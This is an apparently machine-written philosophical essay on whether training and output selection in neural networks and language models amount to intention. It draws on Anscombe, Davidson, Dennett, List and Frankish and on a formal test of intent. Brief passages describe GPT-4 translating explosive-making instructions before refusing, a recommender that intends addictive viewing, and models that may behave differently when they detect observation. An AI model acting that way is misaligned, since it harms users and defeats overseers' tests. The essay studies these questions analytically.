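# Can selection in learned systems be intentional?

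## What is being asked: intention, preference and selection in trained systems

A learned system acquires its behaviour from examples or rewards, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most current learned systems are artificial neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The best known are language models, which learn to predict and produce text and usually undergo further training with reward. People say that training "selects" some dispositions over others, and that the trained program "chooses" one word, or one move in a game, from many possible ones. Whether any of this is intention or only looks like it is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having it happen to you.

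Biology has the same two kinds of selection. Natural selection gave the hawk its eyes, but few people think evolution did so intentionally. A hawk also selects when it dives at one pigeon in a flock, and many people would say it is trying to catch that pigeon. Learned systems have a counterpart to each case, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. "Intentional", "preference" and "choice" each have more than one meaning, so it helps to distinguish those meanings first.

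### The uses of "intentional"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe set the terms of the modern debate in *Intention* (1957), which divides the subject into three: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. One person can show all three. On Monday Ruth tells her neighbour that she is going to paint her fence on Saturday, which expresses an intention she has not yet acted on. On Saturday she paints the fence on purpose, which is an intentional action. Her further intention in painting it is to sell the house.

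A person can intend to do something without having started to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. A person may also do something intentionally with no further aim, such as drumming on the table. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. She allowed "For no particular reason" as an answer, whereas "I did not know I was doing that" shows that the question does not apply.

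The boundary of intentional action is disputed even for people. Suppose a man pumps water into a house, knows that the water is poisoned, and says that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. For Anscombe, this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as poisoning them intentionally, though he never intended to. The same disagreement will arise whenever a verdict on a machine depends on a foreseen side effect.

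There is also a dispute about which use is basic. Most philosophers now take intention to be a mental state of being set on doing something or bringing something about, and explain the other uses in terms of it. Michael Bratman's version ties this state to planning. A minority, including Michael Thompson, think that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, however little progress they have made. This view has trouble with intentions such as not being hit by a car on the walk home, because it is hard to name the action in progress. For learned systems, the dispute affects where to look for intention. One would look for a state inside the system on the first view, and at how the things it does fit together over time on the second.

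Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense. Beliefs, hopes and pictures all have intentionality, and so does a map of Lisbon, even though a map doesn't intend anything.

Aboutness is easy to confuse with purpose in neural networks because researchers do find internal states that appear to be about things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how to test whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Researchers train a simple classifier to read "singular" or "plural" off the network's internal activity, then erase that information and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. If both steps succeed, and some theory also explains what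 would make the state correct or mistaken, there is a case for aboutness, but this doesn't show that the network has a purpose. The two notions are related, because an intention is about what one means to do. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, treats whether language models act intentionally as a question about beliefs and desires, which are states with content. On that approach, intentional action requires aboutness and a good deal more.

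### Belief, desire and the word "because"

In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential statement of what more is needed. Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. The chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning that consensus and making the causal view dominant again.

Davidson's essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), starts from what he called a primary reason. This combines a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, but also a sense of duty or a passing whim) with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. For example, Ruth wants to make the house easier to sell and believes that painting the fence will do so. On Davidson's account, an act is intentional when such a pair both makes sense of it and causes it.

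Whether a reason makes sense of an act depends on how one describes the act. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one act. His wish to turn on the light gives him a reason to flip the switch, but not to alert the prowler. The same event can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so the question of whether an output was intentional is incomplete unless it specifies a description.

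For the causal part, Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks exercise would help may exercise only because his friends were going to the gym. Davidson could see no better way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it than to say that the reason causes the action. The same point applies to machines. A language model may give exactly the answer a helpful and well-informed person would have written, and it is then easy to compose a reason that fits. The fit shows that the answer was reasonable, but not that anything like that reason produced it.

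One objection to the view that reasons cause actions was that causation requires laws, and no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson replied that some law must cover the case, but it need not use the same vocabulary as the causal claim. A hurricane can cause a catastrophe although no law of nature mentions hurricanes or catastrophes. Similarly, the laws behind an action may be neurological or physical. If he is right, a complete arithmetical description of a network's operation does not by itself rule out reasons in the network, any more than chemistry rules them out in a brain.

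Davidson did not think that his two conditions were sufficient. Suppose a waiter wants to annoy a guest and believes that dropping his tray would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the tray falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, and they would also make sense of it as an action, yet he did not drop the tray on purpose. They have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson lost hope of defining that way without using the notion of intention. He also came to think that he had been wrong to treat intending as the easy part, because a person can intend to do something before acting, when there is no action yet for the reason to explain. He eventually regarded this kind of intending as the basic notion.

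"Direction of fit" is the usual way to distinguish the belief from the desire in such a pair, and the usual example is Anscombe's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, in that they ought to change to match the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopping list.

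Michael Smith distinguished belief from desire in a way that could almost serve as a test to run on a network. He proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the subject has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to last and to dispose the subject to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. One can repair the test by requiring that the subject accept the perception as accurate, but that acceptance is itself a belief, so the test would rely on the concept it was meant to explain. Their argument does not undermine the contrast between list and record as a picture, but it counts against identifying a network's beliefs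 or desires merely from which internal states survive contrary input.

### Whose preferences?

"Preference" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a ranking of options in someone's mind (a mental preference) or a pattern in what they choose (a revealed preference). A diner might order the salad every day because she wrongly believes the soup contains nuts. Her revealed preference is for salad, although she likes soup better and would order it if she knew it had no nuts. People can also have mental preferences about things they can't choose. For example, most people would rather have sun than rain on their holiday.

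Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether preferences in economics are real phenomena behind behaviour or only redescriptions of it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the first view, holding that preferences are as real as electrons in physics. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the revealed-preference theory untenable and takes a preference to be a person's overall comparative judgement of the options. Guala rejects both sides and treats preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, whatever mechanism underlies them.

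A learned system can easily have a revealed preference if that means only a pattern in its behaviour. Any program with uneven outputs has such a pattern, as does a loaded die that "favours" six. Finding the pattern does not settle whether there is a mental preference behind it. Someone who thinks that preferences only redescribe behaviour will see no further question, but on Guala's view we still need to ask whether the pattern would change with something that works as a belief, as the diner's would if she learned what was in the soup.

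The phrase "training on human preferences" can also mislead, because the preferences belong to the people who rate the model's answers. It refers to a late stage in making a chatbot, in which, as Millière and Buckner describe it, developers use responses that people have ranked to adjust the model towards helpful, honest and harmless output. A rater marks one of two answers as better, and training then makes answers of that kind more probable. The model's output comes to resemble the raters' rankings, which is a revealed preference at most. Similarly, a radio playlist compiled from listeners' votes matches their taste without having any taste of its own. The model may differ from the playlist in this respect, but the name of the procedure is no evidence that it does.

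### Training by error and training by reward

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers attached to its connections. There are two main ways to decide how training changes the weights.

Training by error requires a known right answer. Given the words "To be or not to", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program looks up the next token in the text, "be", and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, over millions or billions of examples produces a network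 that predicts text well.

Training by reward needs only a score for the action a system takes, so nobody has to know what the best action would have been. The system has a policy, which maps situations to probabilities of actions. It takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In the policy-gradient method, the training program makes that action more probable in proportion to its reward. It does this by gradient ascent, which makes small changes to the policy in the direction that raises expected reward.

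The smallest possible case has two actions, A and B, each with a score of 0 and therefore a probability of 0.5. After each try the program changes each action's score by

learning rate × reward × (1 if the system took this action, otherwise 0, minus the action's probability).

Suppose the learning rate is 1, and the system happens to take A and earns a reward of 1. The score of A changes by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5, and the score of B by 1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5. To turn the scores back into probabilities, we raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total. The powers are 1.65 for A and 0.61 for B, so the probability of A is now 1.65/2.26, or about 0.73. A second rewarded try of A would raise it to about 0.82. The steps get smaller as A becomes more probable.

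This update doesn't compare A with B. If B had come up first and also earned 1, its probability would now be 0.73. When both actions earn the same reward, the updates cancel on average over many tries, but a single run can drift towards whichever action came up early. (Engineers often subtract an average reward to reduce this effect.) Training by error uses nearly the same arithmetic. If a text had shown A to be the right answer, one step of gradient descent on the error would have moved the two scores by the same +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is that A would then have come from somebody else's text rather than from the system's own try.

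A real network computes its scores from its weights for each input instead of storing them, so a training step on one example also changes its behaviour on others, sometimes in ways nobody planned.

Both kinds of training have a standard that works like the list Anscombe's shopper carries: when the output does not match the standard, the output has to change. The people who picked the text or defined the reward set this standard, and its existence does not show whether the network contains a copy of it or any standard at all. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a language model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that prediction error shaped it. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. The same caution ought to apply to the opposite inference, that a system shaped by reward must want reward.

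### From scores to a word

After training, the weights usually stay fixed and the model produces text one token at a time. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and, for simplicity, only three continuations are possible. The network gives "are" a score of 2, "were" a score of 1 and "is" a score of 0. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, as before, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It prints "are" if the number is below 0.67, "were" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "is" if it is above 0.91. It adds the word to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

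The system divides the scores by a setting called temperature before this conversion. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "are" rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. The user or developer can set the temperature, or skip the draw and always take the most probable token.

So if the model prints "were", the explanation of why it printed that rather than "are" ends with a random number. This seems to count against the idea that the model selects its words for reasons, though perhaps not strongly. A shopper who tosses a coin to choose between two brands of oats still buys breakfast on purpose. In Davidson's terms, her act is intentional as buying breakfast, even if none of her reasons favours one brand over the other. Similarly, a model's reply might in principle be intentional as an answer to a question even if its particular wording is a matter of chance. Removing the random draw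 makes the output predictable, but that is no sign of purpose, since a calculator's output is predictable too.

### Two selections, two questions

Training selection is the change in a system's parameters (its weights) during learning, which makes some dispositions stronger than others. It happens to the system. Output selection is what a trained system does when it produces one output or action among those it could produce. Both can be called "choice", and confusing the two leads to a lot of loose arguments, such as the claim that a model "chose" to be polite because training favoured polite answers.

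In training by reward, the selection of an output and the selection in training are linked, because the reward could strengthen A only if the system had produced A. They are still different events with different mechanisms. In the example above, A was selected as an output by a draw at even odds, and it was selected in training by the change to two scores that followed.

For training selection, the question is whether anything in the process, apart from the people who set it up, aims at the result. The engineers have intentions, but these are not the system's, just as a breeder's intention to produce a calm dog is not the dog's. It is not obvious what in the update rule could have an intention. For output selection, the question is whether the trained system ever intends to do something or bring something about, and whether it produces the output because of that intention. Answering "no"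 to the question about training would not settle the question about outputs, since evolution had no intentions but produced animals that do.

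## Reading intention from behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the least demanding test for whether a trained system's outputs are intentional. In his view, if treating the system as an agent with certain beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than any other practical method, then it has those beliefs and desires, and it acts intentionally when it acts on them. The test does not require finding an intention inside the system.

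### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers or evolution built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because we set it for seven. From the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given what it can perceive and what it needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those attitudes. In Frankish's example, we expect a dehydrated animal near water to walk to the water unless it believes there is a predator there. We can't predict its exact path or pace, any more than we could predict a person's.

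Dennett concluded that any system this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The system does not have to store each belief as a separate item or be conscious of any of them.

This view has a lot in its favour. People ascribed beliefs to each other for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons, so the practice can't depend on a theory of the brain. We also ascribe beliefs to dogs and chess programs, and Dennett saw no principled point at which doing so becomes a mere figure of speech. Belief is still a matter of fact on this view, because a pattern in a system's behaviour can exist whether or not anyone has noticed it, and an observer who misses it will make worse predictions.

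Dennett added that we should take the intentional stance only where the other stances could not feasibly give the same predictions, and that we should not ascribe more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. For example, it may be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but because it can't tell a room from a fish tank, we could at most ascribe to it the belief that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

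### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett but wants agency to be a fact about the system rather than about its interpreters. He sets three conditions for free will. The first is intentional agency, which means the system acts in a goal-directed way on states such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, which means it could take different courses of action. The third is causal control, which means its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who breaks a window does not. Agency and causal control matter most for intention, since together they come close to Davidson's requirement that a reason both make sense of an act and cause it.

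Dennett defined agency by successful prediction, whereas List treats successful explanation as evidence of agency. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but they don't define gravity as that explanatory success. On List's view, a system could therefore look like an agent for years and still turn out not to be one.

List also puts more weight on alternatives than Dennett does. Dennett sometimes held that a free act does not need them, and cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, though not without abandoning his values. More generally, he argues that whenever we explain an act by the agent's goals, we already assume that the agent had several options, assessed them in light of those goals and took one on that basis. The assessment can be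 anything from slow deliberation to instinct.

Like Davidson, List thinks that a system can be nothing but arithmetic at one level of description and still act for reasons at another. He adds that the lower level may explain less. For example, a full account of a voter's neurons would explain her vote less well than her desire for lower taxes.

List treats determinism in a similar way, since what is possible depends on how much of the system's state we hold fixed. For example, a language model picks its next word using a random number, which usually comes from a formula that starts from a stored number, the seed. If we hold the weights, the text and the seed fixed, the model can print only "were", but if we fix only the text and any beliefs and desires the model has, it could print "were" or "are". He thinks the possibilities that matter for choice are those that remain open when we describe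 the system as an agent.

However, many things have possibilities of this kind. Even a tossed coin does if we describe the toss without the force of the thumb. List can rightly answer that treating a coin as an agent doesn't explain it any better, but then the condition of alternative possibilities excludes little that the condition of agency doesn't already exclude. Keshet goes further and argues that sampling is not choosing at all.

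Causal control is a more demanding condition. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. In List's example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention, he would have kept his arm down. With it, he would have raised his arm even if his neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern, so the exact pattern is too specific to be what made the difference. To show that an AI system controls its outputs, one would need to find states that work like beliefs and goals, make the difference to its outputs in this sense, and explain those outputs better than the algorithm does.

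List thinks that many AI systems are good candidates for agency. Error-based training only pushes a language model towards better predictions, but keeping track of how things are would often improve those predictions, so the model might acquire states that work like beliefs as a by-product. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. He doesn't claim to settle whether any current system meets all three conditions.

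### What a chatbot could want

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. In a passage from their 2025 book, quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" and put it on a par with humans. Their argument is holistic and starts from how observers make sense of a chatbot, which is by ascribing many attitudes to it at once. Observers might say that it gave the right answer because it understood the question, knew the answer and wanted to help, and none of these ascriptions explains much without the others.

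According to Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Cappelen and Dever also treat desire holistically. They adopt an existing list of eight marks of desire and require a system to show enough of them, not all. Someone who desires a thing tends to do what they believe will bring it about, take pleasure when it seems to have come about, believe it is good and notice information that bears on it. Other marks concern pain and what the system needs to survive. A chatbot with a goal in its instructions plausibly acts towards the goal and picks out the relevant information, but nobody has shown that it feels pleasure. On Cappelen and Dever's account, a lack of pleasure need not rule out desire.

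This account is weak because there is no agreed threshold for "enough", so two people who agree on everything a chatbot does may still disagree about whether it wants anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, the fact that we easily ascribe attitudes to chatbots is weak evidence that they have them.

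Frankish starts from Dennett's view because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt, yet he credits them with much less than Cappelen and Dever do. He asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old version of OpenAI's chatbot, a series of questions about the novelist Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish asked where Sally should go if she wanted to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married, it sent her to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted the drift of these answers without ascribing to the model a belief about where Balzac was married. (On another trial it said Paris.)

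Beliefs alone don't lead anyone to act, so an interpreter has to find desires as well, and Frankish sees a dilemma here. People talk because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone. The intentional stance has us ascribe the desires that a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. It doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or get on with others, so it gains nothing by informing anybody. But if talking serves no desire of the model's, the model has no reason to say anything, and we can't make sense of the answers we have just predicted so well.

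Frankish's solution is to compare the model to a chess program. The program doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, so the minimal desire we can ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. A language model, he suggests, has one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, the model said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a good move. In Davidson's terms, the reply was intentional as a move in the game but not as an act of informing Frankish.

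He also considers the idea that the model wants to predict the next word. To use that idea, we would have to ascribe to the model beliefs about exact sequences of words, and our predictions would be no better than those from the design stance.

Frankish's conclusion depends on how little the chatbots of the time did. He grants that the chat game might predict people equally well if we looked only at their words. We ascribe richer desires to people because their words are connected with everything else they do. As Friedman and Duede describe, language models can now run searches, work in coding environments and send e-mails. It is hard to describe a model that books the cheaper of two flights as only making conversation, and the preferences that researchers have measured in language models may also call for more than one desire. Frankish could reply that the model still has no needs, but he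 ascribes a desire to a chess program, which has no needs either, because doing so helps us predict its moves. Better predictions would then seem to justify ascribing further desires to a language model.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Someone who does something to bring about an outcome would usually not bother if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition that can apply to programs. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

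Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A delivers the parcel on time, which is worth 10 to the robot, but breaks a vase, which is worth −1. Route B delivers the parcel late, which is worth 0, but saves fuel worth 2 and breaks nothing. The robot takes route A. To find out which outcomes it intended, we give route B each outcome of route A in turn, without changing anything else, and compare the totals again.

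| Guaranteed on both routes | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 |
| Punctual delivery | 9 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| A broken vase | 9 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Both | 9 | 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 |

If on-time delivery is guaranteed, route B is at least as good as route A, so the robot intended to deliver on time. If the broken vase is guaranteed, route A is still far better, so the robot did not intend to break the vase. Route B is also at least as good if both outcomes are guaranteed, but this does not make the broken vase intended, because the definition requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative as good, and on-time delivery is enough by itself.

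The definition refers to sets because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose punctuality is worth only 5, but route A also lets the robot collect a second parcel worth 5. Route A is again worth 9. Guaranteeing either benefit on route B raises its value to only 7, but guaranteeing both raises it to 12, so the robot intended both.

A further refinement deals with luck. On some days the customer may be away, so that the delivery counts as punctual whichever route the robot takes. On those days it did not intentionally make the delivery punctual, because nothing it did affected the matter. The full definition therefore applies to an outcome in a particular setting, which is one way that all the chance factors could turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

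expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with certain outcomes fixed as π would have made them in certain settings.

The fixed outcomes must include the one in question, and the settings in which it is fixed must include the present one. The inequality must fail if we drop any of the fixed outcomes or settings. The utilities and probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, so an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

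The comparison of policies comes from a definition Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. As Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable concerned, the outcome is possible under its policy, and the outcome is the best one the policy could produce. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if the variable gives it a reason for its policy.

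Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks out the wrong outcomes. Suppose a program recommends videos and gets more reward the longer people watch, with the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. It can't make anyone fall asleep, but it can keep people watching by showing them addictive videos. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the only watching it intends is by viewers who have fallen asleep. Under the newer definition, it intends the watching that its choice of videos causes.

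Both the vase and Anscombe's poisoned water are foreseen side effects. If the household were certain to be poisoned anyway, the man would have at least as much reason to keep pumping, so he does not intend to poison them. The test does not decide whether he poisons them intentionally, and Anscombe and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about that. It also does not help with Davidson's waiter, whose tray falls because his hands shake, since the definition applies to decisions and the waiter has not made one.

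### Coins, bananas and explosives

Nobody can simply read a network's utilities and beliefs off its weights. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition that doesn't mention utility. The experimenter fixes an outcome and observes whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and fixing any less would not have changed the policy, the system intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that would choose the best policy under every intervention and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

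They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues took a system trained by reward on such levels and put the coin directly in front of it. The system still ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour did not change when the coin was practically guaranteed, so by this test it had not been running to get the coin. Another system, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. The two systems might have behaved identically on ordinary levels. Strictly, the result for the first system shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, since it isn't feasible to check every combination of outcomes.

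For language models, the experimenter changes the prompt. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at the banana. This control shows that GPT-4 wasn't responding to the mention of just any fruit. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 steered the conversation first to monkeys and then to the fruit.

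Other cases are less clear. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves, but recommended aspirin once the user said an ambulance was on its way. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. This case has no equivalent of the apple, so GPT-4 may simply have given the usual advice for each situation.

In the last and most awkward case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach them this. Alternatively, naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 give more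 weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness, in which case it may have intended to. A third prompt that named C-4 without saying the user knew how to make it would at least show whether that claim had anything to do with the refusal. Each of these cases is a single conversation, so they illustrate how one might use the test but don't measure how often GPT-4 intends anything.

The test gives a yes or a no, whereas Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures that come in degrees, one of agency and one of intention (the "intention quotient"). He uses them after an autonomous system has caused harm, to examine what it did and help decide who or what was responsible.

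### Thermostats and lookup tables

Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers a very wide range of systems. If a wood stove keeps a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so by this test it had been running the boiler in order to keep the room warm. Gradient descent also passes the test. If someone corrected a network's outputs before the training program computed the error, the error would be close to zero and the weights would hardly change. The training process would therefore intend low error, in whatever sense a thermostat intends a warm room.

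A follower of Dennett can accept these as very simple intentions. List would not, because he thinks we should treat something as a choice-making agent only if that explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. The thermostat's behaviour is explained by its wiring, and each step of gradient descent by a short rule. A large trained network's behaviour may have no such simple explanation. On List's approach, output selection could therefore involve intention even if training selection did not.

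List groups chess programs with thermostats, since we can describe a chess program as a fixed function from positions to moves. Frankish, following Dennett, says that an opponent can predict the program's moves only by considering what it wants and believes. The function exists, but nobody could compute it during a game. If a better explanation means one that is better for us, whether the program is an agent seems to depend on how fast we can calculate, which is an odd result for a realist like List. List himself notes that if we have to mention the program's objective to specify the function, we may not have eliminated the goal from the description.

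In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a problem for any purely behavioural view. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour, and store them in a table. Whenever you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, and the intentional stance would predict them equally well, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own. It could also pass the banana test if its programmers had included the right conversations.

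One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even with only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. So a good conversation is still strong evidence of something more than a table, but this doesn't answer the objection to Dennett's definition, which was meant to apply to any object at all.

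List's view handles this case better, because it treats the machine's replies only as evidence of agency, which we could overrule after looking inside. The table arguably lacks causal control too. If we changed the entry for one conversation so that Balzac had married in Paris, the machine would still answer Berdychiv in all the others, so it has no single state that works as its belief about the wedding. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible conversations, so it has to use the same weights in many of them. Those shared weights could hold a state that works as a belief across conversations, though this doesn't prove that the model has beliefs.

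### Frames and utilities

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a choice the observer makes beforehand. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The observer has to decide how to apply each of these conditions. For example, we could count a program's random number generator as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

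If this is right, there is no answer to whether a system has intentions until we have chosen such a frame. This may do little damage to claims about intention, since speed is also relative to a frame and we can still enforce speed limits. Davidson had already made intentional action relative to a description, and few people concluded that intentional action isn't real. Some frames are also more useful than others. Giving the broken thermostat a goal predicts nothing that we couldn't predict by knowing it was stuck. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though they leave open which principles are defensible.

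A more serious worry is that the formal test presupposes the agent's utilities. The delivery example assumed that the robot valued punctuality at 10 and breaking the vase at −1. Suppose instead that the robot gets 10 for breaking the vase, nothing for punctuality and 2 for saving fuel. It still takes route A, by 10 to 2. But if we guarantee that the vase will be broken, route B wins by 12 to 10, so this time the robot intended to break it. Someone who has only seen the robot take route A can't tell the two cases apart. More generally, as Abel and colleagues point out, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other.

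The behavioural version avoids the problem by changing the situation instead of assuming the utilities. If we guarantee a punctual delivery, the first robot switches to route B while the vase-breaker stays on route A. If we smash the vase beforehand, the vase-breaker switches and the first robot doesn't. The experimenter still has to assume that the robot has understood the change, which was the difficulty with the explosive. The experimenter also has to assume that the robot divides the world into the same outcomes as they do, and that it pursues its goals well enough for a change of route to be evidence of them. None of these assumptions is safe for language models, but we can check them with further experiments, unlike a guess about utilities.

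### Behaviour before mechanism

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't bypass behaviour by looking for a network's intentions directly inside it. Suppose a classifier finds an internal state that is present whenever a model treats a sentence as true. The state could be a belief, but it could also be what Bratman calls acceptance, which means relying on something for practical purposes. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides behaviour as belief does, so the classifier could easily confuse the two. To tell them apart, we have to change the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes.

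They compare this to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint about the study of neural circuits. Nobody would come up with the idea of flight by examining an ostrich feather. In a real example, researchers studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but those signals turned out to be mainly communication. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals, which led them to discover the mechanism that filters them.

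For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training, and observing what changes. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capacity in question. The banana test with its apple comes closer to this than the aspirin test. Varying the conditions matters because a result from one conversation may not hold in the next. In a study they discuss, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

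Friedman and Duede leave open whether language models have mental states, and think that many practical questions about the models don't depend on the answer. Their argument supports the claim that nobody could identify an intention from a network's internal states without also knowing how the network behaves. Because they leave the question of mental states open, it doesn't support Dennett's stronger claim that successful prediction is sufficient for belief and desire. They acknowledge that behavioural tests also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If so, we may need evidence from inside the network to know whether to trust the tests.

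## Learning from reward as a source of goals and desires

We can ask how a system came to behave as it does, as well as what it does and what goes on inside it. If a rat presses a lever because food followed earlier presses, it is natural to think that the rat presses in order to get food. Some psychologists and philosophers think that such a history of reward makes talk of purpose unnecessary, while others think it explains what a purpose is.

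### Skinner's replacement for purpose

The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, argued that natural selection, the conditioning of individuals and the evolution of cultures are processes of the same kind. In each, variations arise and their consequences determine which last. In operant conditioning, the variations are things an animal happens to do, and a reinforcer such as food makes the animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Skinner called this selection in progress, because an experimenter can watch it from moment to moment. Conditioning can also build complicated behaviour in stages. To teach a pigeon to turn in a circle, a trainer rewards a slight turn of the head, then only a quarter turn, then only a half turn.

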